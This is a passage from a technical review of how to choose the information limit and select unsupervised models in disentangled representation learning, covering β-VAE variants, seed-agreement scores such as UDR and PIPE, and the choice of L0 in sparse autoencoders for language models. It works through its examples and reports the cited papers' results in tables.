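Real images also contain unwanted variation that takes information to encode. Suppose images vary along 100 perpendicular directions. Two of them are factors, with variances of 16 and 4. Ten are texture, with a variance of 1 each, and the other 88 are pixel noise, with 0.1 each. With no code, the squared error is 38.8. Encoding the factors precisely reduces it to 18.8, and encoding the texture as well reduces it to 8.8. Texture lowers the error by 10, more than the smaller factor does, so the saturation rule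 would raise the limit until the code held 12 directions. Pixel noise is less of a problem because encoding any one direction of it lowers the error by at most 0.1.

A faint factor is easy to miss on the curve because encoding it barely lowers the reconstruction error. A factor that changes ten pixels, each with a variance of 0.1, can lower the error by at most 1. If the error varies by 2 between seeds, three seeds are too few to detect that drop reliably.

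The total information also doesn't determine how that information is divided among the latents. When the factors have equal variances, a linear VAE that mixes them has the same reconstruction curve as one that keeps them separate, so no stopping test based on this curve can distinguish the two codes.

### Choosing the code size for physical systems

The closest thing to a test of the rule is *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed the β-TCVAE. They simulated families of physical systems. The systems in a family obey the same equation but have different hidden settings, such as the viscosity of a fluid. An encoder compresses one simulation into a code of 0 to 4 numbers. A decoder uses this code and the starting state of a second simulation of the same system to predict how the second one unfolds.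 The two simulations start differently, so the code helps only if it describes the hidden settings.

They trained three seeds at each size and looked for the smallest size beyond which the error improved by no more than it varied between seeds. The error curve alone usually left two candidates. To choose between them, they ran a principal component analysis on the codes and checked whether an additional latent added any structure related to the factors. The table shows mean errors, which are comparable only within a row:

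| Numbers in the code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Size chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid with shock fronts, training error (× 10⁻³) | 2.25 | 1.01 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Flow past a cylinder, error after 1 step (%) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | – |
| Flow past a cylinder, error after 50 steps (%) | 36.1 | 29.9 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 31.5 | 1 |
| Model of nerve impulses, training error (× 10⁻⁵) | 30.9 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 2 |

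The chosen sizes equal the true numbers of factors, which are one for each fluid (viscosity) and two for the nerve model. Four smaller case studies, including a ball bouncing in boxes of different widths and heights, also gave the right number.

The cylinder result is weaker than it looks. The error after one step was lowest with no code at all, so Chen and colleagues used the error after 50 steps instead. On that measure, size 1 is 9.5 points better than size 2, but their standard deviations across seeds are 6.1 and 7.4 points, and size 4 is within 2 points of size 1. The check on the codes also relied on viscosity labels. With two latents, the second principal component accounted for 26% of the variance, which Chen and colleagues attributed to noise because the codes varied with viscosity along a single line. Without the labels, that component might well have been mistaken for a second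 factor. The nerve model was clearer because its third component accounted for no variance.

The fluid with shock fronts also shows that a factor can affect the error too little to be encoded. Viscosity matters mostly at the shock front, which fills a small part of the picture. When the decoder was trained to predict only the next step, errors in the smooth regions dominated the loss, and the encoder gave nearly the same code for every viscosity. With the same encoder and a decoder trained on the whole simulation, the code changed steadily in one direction as viscosity increased.

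The code for the nerve model had the right number of latents, but each latent depended on both parameters. Chen and colleagues fitted a formula that gives the two latents from the two parameters, k and β (here a recovery rate). Around the middle of the range, moving k across its whole range shifts one latent by about −0.16 and the other by +0.08, while moving β shifts both by about 0.06.

### Learning the number of latents

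Li (2026), in *NGN*, makes the size of the bottleneck trainable. The bottleneck is a list of terms, each sending one noisy number to the decoder. A learned boundary t sets how many terms are on, counting from the start of the list. Terms near the boundary are partly on, so the gradient shows whether another term would lower the error. The loss includes a penalty λt, where λ falls to zero during training, and a second penalty that pulls t towards a whole number.

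To test this, Li drew points from a box with 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8 dimensions, placed the box at a random angle in a 16-dimensional space and bent it with a smooth function. The bottleneck had ten terms available. With ten seeds per dimension, the learned number of terms matched the true dimension in 49 of 50 runs. The other run used 7 terms for an 8-dimensional box, and its error was about 60 times the typical error.

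These conditions are very favourable because the data have no noise or texture, and every side of the box has the same length, so there are no faint dimensions. The method still depends on the penalty λ. In a separate regression task, Li trained 500 models with penalties from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². Higher penalties generally gave smaller sizes, though most sizes persisted over a twofold range of λ.

Li did not test whether each term lines up with one side of the box. There is no particular reason to expect this alignment, because any invertible mixture of the eight coordinates also needs eight numbers. A linear VAE also has no preferred axes when the sides are equal. The number of dimensions can also differ from the number of factors, since a smooth code for an angle needs two latents.

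### Predicting the size before training

Guo (2026), in *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders*, predicts the number of bottleneck channels without training a network. The method cuts the images into square patches and finds the principal components of the pixel covariance within a patch. The prediction is the smallest number of components that leaves no more than a chosen share of the variance unexplained. With an allowed error of 1%, it matched the number of channels that trained nonlinear autoencoders needed on 10 of 13 greyscale image datasets and was off by one on the other three. At looser error limits, the trained networks needed progressively fewer channels than predicted.

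In this method, the acceptable reconstruction error determines the size of the bottleneck. For two components with variances of 16 and 4, allowing 25% error gives one channel and allowing 10% gives two. Covariances alone predict this size well, but they cannot identify nonlinear factors, so at tight error limits the size of the bottleneck probably reveals little about which factors produced the images.

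### Letting the decoder learn its noise

All these rules need someone to say when the error is low enough, or what another latent should cost. The σ-VAE avoids this by keeping β at 1 and letting the decoder learn a single noise variance s², shared by all its outputs. With N outputs and a total squared error E, the distortion is

E/(2s²) + (N/2) ln s² + constant

which is smallest at s² = E/N, the average squared error per output. Since the noise variance plays the same role as β, the model in effect sets its own β. As the reconstructions improve, s² falls and each remaining unit of error becomes more expensive.

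In a linear model, the error in every direction that the code uses is s², so s² equals the average variance of the unused directions. In the example with 100 directions and at least 12 latents, s² is 0.1, the level of the pixel noise, which corresponds to a β of 0.1 with a fixed noise variance of 1. The code uses 2.5 and 1.8 nats for the two factors and 1.15 nats for each texture direction. Texture takes 11.5 nats in total, compared with 4.4 for the factors.

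Learning the variance therefore separates signal from pixel noise, but not factors from texture. Most rendered benchmarks have no pixel noise, so s² keeps falling and the rate keeps rising until the network can't reconstruct any better. A small effective β also weakens the pressure to keep components on separate axes. In the linear model with a β of 0.1, mixing two components with variances of 16 and 4 raises the loss by only 0.02 nats.

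### The whole curve from one run

Tracing the curve with a separate model for every setting takes a lot of computation. Bae and colleagues' Multi-Rate VAE needs only one network, which takes β as an input and is trained on many values of it. After training, the user can vary β and read off the rate and the error at each value.

For two components with variances of 16 and 4, the curve looks like this:

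| β | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate (nats) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| Squared error | 20 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The error never levels off. Once both components are in the code, each halving of β halves the error, and the point where the gains start to look negligible depends on how much the error varies between seeds. The rate is more informative because each halving of β adds 0.35 nats for every latent in use. It rises by 0.35 nats per halving down to β = 4 and by 0.69 nats per halving below that, which shows that one latent was active and then two. A full curve can therefore show how many directions the code uses at each β without a stopping test, though the count includes texture as well as the factors.

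One network can cover the whole curve in the linear case because β changes only how precisely the model encodes each direction, not the directions themselves. In *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, Tavakoli and Bose (2026) test whether this property, which the information bottleneck also has for normally distributed data, carries over to real images. They trained an image classifier with no limit on information, froze its internal representation, and then trained a small compressor and decoder for each of eight information budgets. This took 7.7 times less computation than training a full network for each budget. Accuracy averaged over the budgets was 65.6%, compared with 57.3% for the full networks, and most of the advantage came at the tightest budgets. However, the task was to predict labels, so the result is not direct evidence about recovering factors.

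### Flows that rank their latents

Another option is to train with no limit at all and choose the size afterwards. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, do this with a normalising flow, which has as many latents as the image has pixel values. For colour photographs of faces measuring 28 by 28 pixels, that is 2,352. They train it to assign high probability to the images, with a penalty whenever different latents change the image in directions that are not perpendicular. A latent's entropy is then

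½(1 + ln 2π) + average of ln |c|

where c is the change in the image per unit of the latent. Latents with large effects have high entropy. To get a code of size C, the user keeps the C latents with the highest entropy and sets the rest to zero. For linear decoders the method reduces to principal component analysis.

The entropy of the noise in the training images is a natural cutoff for the latents. Galperin and Köthe add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a latent that carries only this noise has an entropy of −1.58 nats. Any latent with an entropy well above that carries more than this noise. But the cutoff depends partly on the noise level, which they picked from a sweep between 0.01 and 0.5, and any structure fainter than the noise is lost.

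The flow compresses well for a model that never trains on reconstruction. On unseen faces, codes of 100 or more latents gave lower errors than autoencoders trained separately for each size. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the entropies dropped to the noise level at a sharp knee close to the true number of factors. The disentanglement scores, where higher is better, were much less impressive:

| | dSprites MIG | dSprites DCI | Shapes3D MIG | Shapes3D DCI |
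|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, penalty weight 1 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Flow, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| β-VAE | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Target C | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The flow's DCI on dSprites is at most 0.19, so most of its latents still mix factors, even though the knee is in about the right place. The penalty weight must also be chosen. On the faces, the probability of unseen images, which needs no labels, was highest at a weight of 1. On dSprites a weight of 0.1 scored better, although the scores at a weight of 1 varied a lot between seeds. Galperin and Köthe also checked which features recur when training starts from a different seed, and agreement between models can also be used to choose a setting without labels.

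## Choosing the limit by comparing trained models

Researchers can also compare models without labels by training the same model from several seeds. If every run learns the same latents, something in the data and the method must favour them, but if the latents differ between runs, the limit on information is probably not forcing any particular code. Several procedures score how well the runs agree, and a researcher can keep the setting, or the single model, that scores highest.

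### Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known procedure, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*.

1. List the settings to compare, such as six values of β, and train models from several seeds at each.
2. Pair each model with a number of others that have the same setting but different seeds.
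3. Score each pair by how close their latents come to matching one-to-one.
4. Give each model the median of its pair scores. To choose a setting, compare the typical scores of the models trained with it.

For step 3, the program predicts each latent of one model from all the latents of the other with a lasso regression, a linear formula whose penalty pushes unneeded weights to zero. It ignores the signs of the weights, because one model may store size on a reversed scale. The weights form a table with a row for each latent of one model and a column for each latent of the other. A latent with an average KL of 0.01 nats or less counts as uninformative, and its row or column is left out of the average. Each remaining row and column receives

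(largest weight)² ÷ (sum of weights)

which is 1 if one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The pair's score is the average over these rows and columns.

Suppose models A, B and C have three latents each, and the third latent of each model ignores the input. A stores position in its first latent and size in its second, B stores them in the opposite order, and both of C's active latents mix the two. The weights might be:

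| | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (position) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A2 (size) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For A and B, the rows give 0.81 ÷ 0.9 = 0.90 and 0.64 ÷ 0.9 = 0.71, and the columns give 0.80 and 0.81. The average is 0.81. For A and C, every row and column gives 0.49 ÷ 1.4 = 0.35, so the pair scores 0.35.

A model that learned only position, and matched A1 exactly, would score 0.67 against A. UDR therefore penalises a missing factor less than a mixed one. Two models that both learned only position would score 1 against each other.

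### Why agreement should signal recovery

Duan and colleagues argue that disentangled representations resemble one another, while entangled ones vary. They start from Rolínek and colleagues' result that a diagonal posterior favours latents with perpendicular effects on the image. If the factors differ in how much they affect the image, only one set of axes meets this condition, up to order and sign. Successful runs should therefore learn the same latents. A failed run can end at any rotation of those axes, so two failed runs are unlikely to match.

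The part of the assumption about failed runs has less support. Duan and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on the same task developed different internal representations, and acknowledge little theory about this. They checked the whole assumption by eye and found that models with high UDR scores had latents with recognisable and similar effects, while models with low scores looked different from one another.

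### The test on 5,400 models

Duan and colleagues scored 5,400 models, covering six kinds of VAE, six settings of each, and 50 seeds per setting on each of three datasets. They took the models for the two fully labelled datasets, dSprites and Shapes3D, from Locatello and colleagues' sweep. Cars3D lacks complete labels, so they judged those models by looking at the images.

They compared UDR's ranking with the rankings from four scores that use labels. The average rank correlation was 0.54 when UDR compared only models with the same setting, and 0.60 when it compared models across all settings. The label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.54 means that UDR orders a random pair of models the same way as a label-based score about 69% of the time, compared with 74% for two label-based scores. These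 averages cover three of the six kinds of VAE. The correlations with MIG alone varied more:

| | dSprites, same setting | dSprites, all settings | Shapes3D, same setting | Shapes3D, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

UDR needs fewer seeds than this test used. For β-VAEs on dSprites, the correlation between UDR and Higgins and colleagues' score rose from 0.51 with five comparisons per model to 0.61 with 45.

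A model's UDR score depends on the models it is compared with, which Duan and colleagues call a herd effect. The score is a median, so a model that separates the factors perfectly scores poorly if most seeds at its setting fail. UDR also gives higher scores to codes with few informative latents. The top-ranked model trained with a rising target C scored 0.895 with only three informative latents, although neither labelled dataset has fewer than five factors. The top β-VAE had five informative latents and scored 0.607. Choosing the setting with the highest UDR could therefore make the limit too tight. Duan and colleagues suggest comparing models that have the same number of informative latents, which leaves the user to decide how many there should be.

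### When models agree on the wrong axes

Agreement shows that the training favours certain axes, but those axes need not be the factors. Suppose two normally distributed factors, like foot length and height, each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their principal components are the sum and the difference, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Lucas and colleagues' theorem implies that a linear VAE with a small enough β puts one of these components in each latent, whatever the seed. Every pair of models then scores 1 on UDR, even though every latent mixes both factors.

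Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, found something similar in real models. They trained 50 β-VAEs on Cars3D with β = 16 and looked for latents that recurred across seeds. The latents fell into seven consistent groups, but three of them mixed information about the camera's position and the car. Most of the groups were also recognisable in β-TCVAE and FactorVAE models, so switching to another kind of VAE would not have exposed this mixing.

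Some of the disagreement with the labels comes from how the labels are defined. Cars3D has one label for the identity of the car, which covers its colour, height and shape, and a model can reasonably separate these. Duan and colleagues make the related point that colour can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. UDR can be high for either description, whereas a label-based score is high only for the one its designers chose. But a latent that changes both the camera angle and the colour of the car is still entangled.

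### Comparing codes by the information they carry

Murphy and colleagues found these groups with a measure that accounts for the noise in a VAE's code. UDR compares only the means of the latents. If two latents have the same means but noise levels of 0.1 and 1, UDR treats them as identical, though the less noisy one gives the decoder far more information.

Their method starts from how well a latent distinguishes pairs of images. For two images with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same noise σ, the overlap between the two posteriors is

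exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² ÷ 8σ²)

which is 1 if the latent cannot tell the images apart and close to 0 if it separates them completely. With means 1 apart, the overlap is 0.61 for σ = 0.5 and nearly zero for σ = 0.1. The program computes the overlap for every pair in a sample of 1,000 images and uses the table to estimate how much information the latent carries. To estimate the information in two latents together, it multiplies their tables entry by entry. The similarity of latents U and V is then

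I(U;V) ÷ √(I(U;U′) × I(V;V′))

where U′ is a second noisy reading of U. Identical latents score 1 and unrelated ones 0. The measure also works for a rounded latent, because a second reading of it is always the same and I(U;U′) is simply its entropy.

On dSprites with β = 4, only the latents for scale recurred across seeds. With β = 16, the latents for horizontal and vertical position recurred too. Murphy and colleagues then compared whole codes, using five models per setting, and found that the total information was mostly similar across seeds. Models trained from different seeds therefore seem to differ mainly in how they divide the information among latents.

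The measure does not rank settings, though one could count the recurring groups at each setting. The quick estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the sample size, about 10 bits for 1,000 images, so whole codes need a slower calculation. Murphy and colleagues used 50 models per setting to find the groups, and someone still has to work out what each group encodes.

### ModelCentrality for generative adversarial networks

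*InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2019) presents ModelCentrality, a method for selecting among trained generative adversarial networks, whose generators turn latents into images. The method treats each trained model in turn as if it were the true model.

1. Generate images with model j, whose latents are known because the program chose them.
2. Encode the images with model i.
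3. Compute Kim and Mnih's score for model i, using the latents of model j in place of the true factors.
4. Repeat with the roles reversed and average the two scores.
5. Pick the model with the highest average similarity to all the others.

Lin and colleagues trained 76 networks called InfoGAN-CR, which learn to make the effect of each latent easy to recognise. They also applied the selection methods to FactorVAE. The results on dSprites were:

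| | InfoGAN-CR, Kim and Mnih's score | InfoGAN-CR, MIG | FactorVAE, Kim and Mnih's score | FactorVAE, MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over seeds, setting tuned with labels | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Model picked by UDR | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Model picked by ModelCentrality | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.37 |

The table's label-tuned FactorVAE row uses a penalty weight of 40, which had the highest MIG of the four weights reported. For the adversarial networks, UDR scores were almost uncorrelated with the label-based scores, and the model UDR selected was slightly worse than the average model. Lin and colleagues attribute this to UDR's lasso regression, which has its own hyperparameter and assumes that the latents of two good models are linearly related.

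The advantage over tuning with labels is smaller than it looks, because ModelCentrality picks one model, which can benefit from a lucky seed, while the top row averages over seeds. For FactorVAE, picking without labels did about as well as tuning with them, but this was an easy case, since weights of 10, 20 and 40 all gave a MIG between 0.40 and 0.43.

Like UDR, ModelCentrality cannot find a good model if most of the pool is bad, and it gives high scores to models that share the same mistake. Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023), in *DAVA*, add that ModelCentrality uses images that one model generates from codes drawn from the prior, which may differ from the codes that model actually uses. The other model may then have to encode images unlike any it was trained on.

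### Shuffling the latents of a single model

Estermann and Wattenhofer's own score, called PIPE, needs only one trained model. It compares two sets of images from the decoder. The first set contains ordinary reconstructions. The second is decoded from codes made by shuffling each latent separately across many images, so a code may combine the first latent of one image with the second latent of another. If each latent holds one independent factor, the shuffled codes should still decode to plausible images.

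Suppose a sprite can be anywhere in a square, and the latents hold the sum and the difference of its coordinates. A sprite in the top right corner has the largest sum, and one in the bottom right corner has the largest difference. Shuffling can put both values in the same code, which then describes a position outside the picture, so the decoder will probably draw something odd.

To measure this, the program trains a classifier for 10,000 steps to tell the two sets apart and computes

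PIPE = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

An accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives a PIPE of 1, and an accuracy of 80% gives 0.4. In the final version, the shuffled values come from a uniform distribution over each latent's range, which worked slightly better.

Estermann and Wattenhofer describe a high PIPE as necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. The mixed codes in Locatello and colleagues' theorem get a perfect score of 1, because their latents are independent and decode to the same images as the unmixed ones. A decoder that outputs the same image for every code also scores 1. Several FactorVAE models did this on MPI3D, so Estermann and Wattenhofer recommend first training an ordinary VAE to see what reconstruction error is achievable, then applying PIPE only to models with a satisfactory error. If the true factors are dependent, a high PIPE is not necessary either, since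 shuffling then produces combinations that are absent from the data.

DAVA uses the same idea to set the limit during training. It raises the target rate C while the classifier cannot tell the two sets of images apart. When the classifier's accuracy rises, C stops increasing and the penalty for producing distinguishable sets increases. DAVA uses the same settings for every dataset. No fixed C would have worked for all of them, because the best C was 100 times as high for dSprites with a noisy background as for ordinary dSprites.

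The table gives mean MIG over five seeds. For the two rival methods, it shows the best setting according to labels and the average over settings:

| | Target C, best setting | Target C, average | β-TCVAE, best setting | β-TCVAE, average | DAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| AbstractDSprites (coloured sprites) | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| MPI3D, rendered | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
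| MPI3D, photographs | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| dSprites | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| dSprites, noisy background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| SmallNORB | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

DAVA closes about two thirds of the gap in score between an average target C and one chosen with labels. That is a good result for a method with no tuning, particularly since the rival method's list of targets included values that DAVA found. On dSprites, DAVA does clearly worse than the label-tuned models, and its score varies a lot between seeds (standard deviation 0.09).

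### Comparing how models train

*Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) compares runs throughout training. For a fixed set of images, the method records the decoder's internal activations after each pass through the data. It measures how similar the activations are for different images at the same time, and for the same image at different times, and uses these similarities to place the images from all seeds on a common map. A statistical distance between two seeds' points on the map measures how differently they trained. A setting's score is the average of these distances, and a low score should indicate disentangling.

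The researchers tested this only on dSprites, varying β and the number of latents, and report positive correlations with label-based scores. As expected, the score was lowest when the number of latents equalled the number of factors. But it also generally rose with β, which is puzzling. By the method's own logic, a higher β should then mean worse disentangling, yet the researchers describe this result as agreeing with Higgins and colleagues, who found the opposite. In another experiment, errors in the labels degraded label-based scores but left this one unchanged, as would be true of any score that doesn't use labels.

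### Labels in published results

Most researchers use labels to choose their models. Lin and colleagues call this typical of the field, and *What We Don't C* (2025) notes that unsupervised methods usually need the true factors for validation. An exception is *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), which used UDR to choose a learning rate and a β.

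The published results for QLAE, *Tripod* and Cliff also used settings or checkpoints chosen with labels. Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, are unusually open about this practice, which they call "oracle validation". Their model, LANCA, is designed to recover factors that cause one another. They tried many settings with one seed each, retrained the best three with three seeds, and ran the best of those with ten, using the true factors to choose at each stage. They argue that this compares the methods' capabilities separately from the problem of selecting a model.

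That is a reasonable aim, but someone with unlabelled data can't choose the setting this way and should expect lower scores than those reported. In Estermann and Wattenhofer's experiments, choosing the setting with labels raised the mean MIG by about 40% for both the target-C method and β-TCVAE.

Choosing individual seeds or checkpoints inflates scores further. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Rolínek and colleagues' β-VAE has a mean score of 0.33 on dSprites with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the best of ten seeds would score about 0.56. Tuning on two seeds and reporting five new ones, as Hsu and colleagues did for QLAE, avoids this additional inflation.

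Tuning can also distort comparisons between methods. Ong and colleagues tuned the β-VAE and FactorVAE for MIG on their simulated physics data, but tuned the causal models for the mean mutual information between matched latents and factors. On a simulation of water flowing from a tank, FactorVAE had the higher MIG (0.42 against 0.02 for LANCA) and LANCA had the higher mutual information (1.12 against 0.43), so each method did better on the score used to tune it. Besides the learning rate, LANCA had about a dozen settings to search and the β-VAE had one. Lin and colleagues warn that a more complex model can get better scores simply because it has more settings to tune.

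### Agreement compared with the saturation rule

No published test appears to compare agreement between seeds with the saturation rule for choosing capacity. The closest is Estermann and Wattenhofer's comparison of UDR, ModelCentrality and PIPE with reconstruction error. They trained 60 models on each of three datasets and checked how well each measure's ranking matched the label-based scores. On rendered MPI3D, the correlations of UDR and reconstruction error changed sign, and ModelCentrality did badly on AbstractDSprites. PIPE's correlations were mostly consistent. But this experiment, like Locatello and colleagues' sweep, only ranked finished models by their error, so it did not test the saturation rule.

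The models that Duan and colleagues scored may already provide the data for a proper test. They include target-C models at six capacities, from 5 to 100 nats, with 50 seeds each on dSprites and Shapes3D. One could plot their reconstruction error against C, find where it levels off, and compare the label-based scores at that capacity with those at the capacity UDR ranks highest. The two rules would probably err in opposite directions, because UDR gives higher scores to codes with few active latents, while the saturation point on dSprites, about 24 nats, is a somewhat loose limit.

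The same test would take longer for quantised codes. Murphy and colleagues needed over five hours to train one QLAE, about as long as training ten β-VAEs. Testing seven settings for the number of values per latent, with six seeds each so that each model could be compared with five others, would take about nine days on their machine.

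## The same choice in sparse autoencoders for language models

Researchers who study the inside of language models have to set a similar limit. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token by a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-2 Small, the list has 768 numbers, and each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few parts, called features, that researchers hope to understand one at a time. These features are analogous to the generative factors of images.

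### How a sparse autoencoder works

For one token, the autoencoder works as follows.

1. The encoder multiplies the activations x by a matrix and adds a constant to each result, which gives one number per latent.
2. A rule sets most of these numbers to zero. The latents that stay above zero are active, and L0 is their average number per token.
3. Each latent has its own direction, a list of numbers as long as x. The decoder multiplies each active latent's value aⱼ by its direction dⱼ and adds the results to a constant list b:

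rebuilt x = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error between x and the rebuilt x. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose active latents might stand for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

The rule in step 2 varies. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest numbers for each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest numbers across a batch of tokens, k per token on average, so some tokens can use more than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and a penalty on activity lowers L0. In each case, researchers have to choose L0 and the dictionary size, which is the number of latents.

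### The cost in bits

To send the code for one token, we have to name the k active latents out of n and give their values. If each value takes B bits, the cost is at most

log₂(number of ways to choose k from n) + kB

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses a simpler upper bound, k(log₂ n + B), which counts the bits needed to list the index and value of each active latent. The paper applies it to a GPT-2 autoencoder with an L0 (k) of 65, 25,000 latents (n) and 7 bits per value (B). Each index takes 14.6 bits, so the total is 65 × (14.6 + 7) ≈ 1,405 bits. The order of the list carries no information, and leaving it out saves 302 bits, which reduces the total to about 1,100. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits, but the autoencoder loses some detail, explaining 93% of the variance.

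L0 limits the information in the code much more than the dictionary size does. Doubling the dictionary to 50,000 latents adds one bit to the index of each active latent, or 65 bits in total. Doubling L0 to 130 raises the code's length from about 1,100 bits to 2,080.

### More latents than dimensions

The image models mostly compressed thousands of pixels into a handful of latents. Sparse autoencoders for language models instead have far more latents than the input has numbers, because language models appear to store more features than they have dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that principal component analysis finds at most 768 components, one per input dimension, which is too few to give each feature its own.

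Recovering 25,000 values from 768 numbers is possible only if nearly all the values are zero. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most k of n features are active, random directions allow exact recovery once the number of dimensions is on the order of k ln(n/k). For n = 25,000, this is about 390 when k = 65, half of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and about 2,400 when k = 650, three times as many as GPT-2 has.

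The methods for images mostly assumed that the factors were independent, but if the factors are normally distributed, a rotated code can satisfy this assumption as well as the true one. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are rare, which can distinguish the two codes. Suppose two independent features each appear in 1% of tokens. A code with one latent for each feature has an average of 0.02 active latents per token. A code that stores their sum and difference needs both latents whenever either feature appears, which raises the average to about 0.04.

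Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a general version. If at most K features are active at once, and their directions overlap little enough, any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly needs at least K active latents for some inputs, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K. The theorem requires every combination of K features to occur at varied strengths, which is a strong assumption about text.

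### Training at the wrong L0

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the autoencoder with the lowest error at each value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and they test this on artificial activations built from known features.

Their main toy model has 50 features with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions. The features are randomly correlated, some are more common than others, and 11 are active on average. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 50 latents on 15 million samples:

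| L0 in training | What the latents learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes correlated features, and those for common features are the worst |
| 11 | Each latent matches one true feature |
| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are still correct |

A smaller model with five features shows how the features mix. Its true L0 is 2, and one feature can be correlated with each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. When the correlation was positive, the latents for the four features each picked up some of the fifth. When it was negative, they picked up a negative amount of it, and when there was no correlation, they picked up none. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a small negative component for Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together.

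When the limit is too tight, a β-VAE mostly drops the factors that matter least to reconstruction, while a sparse autoencoder with too low an L0 blends features together.

Whether the limit tightens or loosens during training also matters. An autoencoder that started with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually down to 11 learned the correct features. One that started at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end. The schedule that worked is the opposite of the one Burgess and colleagues used for image models, which begins with a tight limit and loosens it.

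### Why the loss rewards mixing

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂, and each has strength 1 when present. In 40% of inputs only the first is present, in another 40% both are, and in 20% neither is. The autoencoder has two latents, but only one may be active for each input.

- **Correct directions.** One latent points along f₁ and the other along f₂. When only the first feature is present, the error is 0. When both are present, the code has to leave one out, and the squared error is 1. The average is 0.4.
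- **A mixed direction.** The first latent points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ instead. The error is now 0.31 when only the first feature is present and 0.08 when both are, so the average is 0.15.

Mixing cuts the error by more than half, so training to minimize error favors it. Another dictionary reconstructs every input exactly by pointing one latent along f₁ and the other along f₁ + f₂, but neither latent represents f₂ alone. If both latents may be active at once, the correct directions also give zero error, so mixing no longer has an advantage.

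Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when some inputs have more active features than the limit allows, slightly mixing the features in the correct dictionary always lowers its error. Their proof covers an autoencoder without the added constants. The proof implies positive mixing even for independent features, but the trained autoencoders mixed features according to their correlation, probably because the constants absorb the average activity.

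In the larger toy model, the autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while the true dictionary restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. A researcher comparing the two on the usual plot of error against L0 would reject the true dictionary.

### An indicator that needs no labels

If many latents absorb part of the same feature, their directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions. The cosine similarity is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. If two unit-length directions each have a component of 0.3 along the same feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

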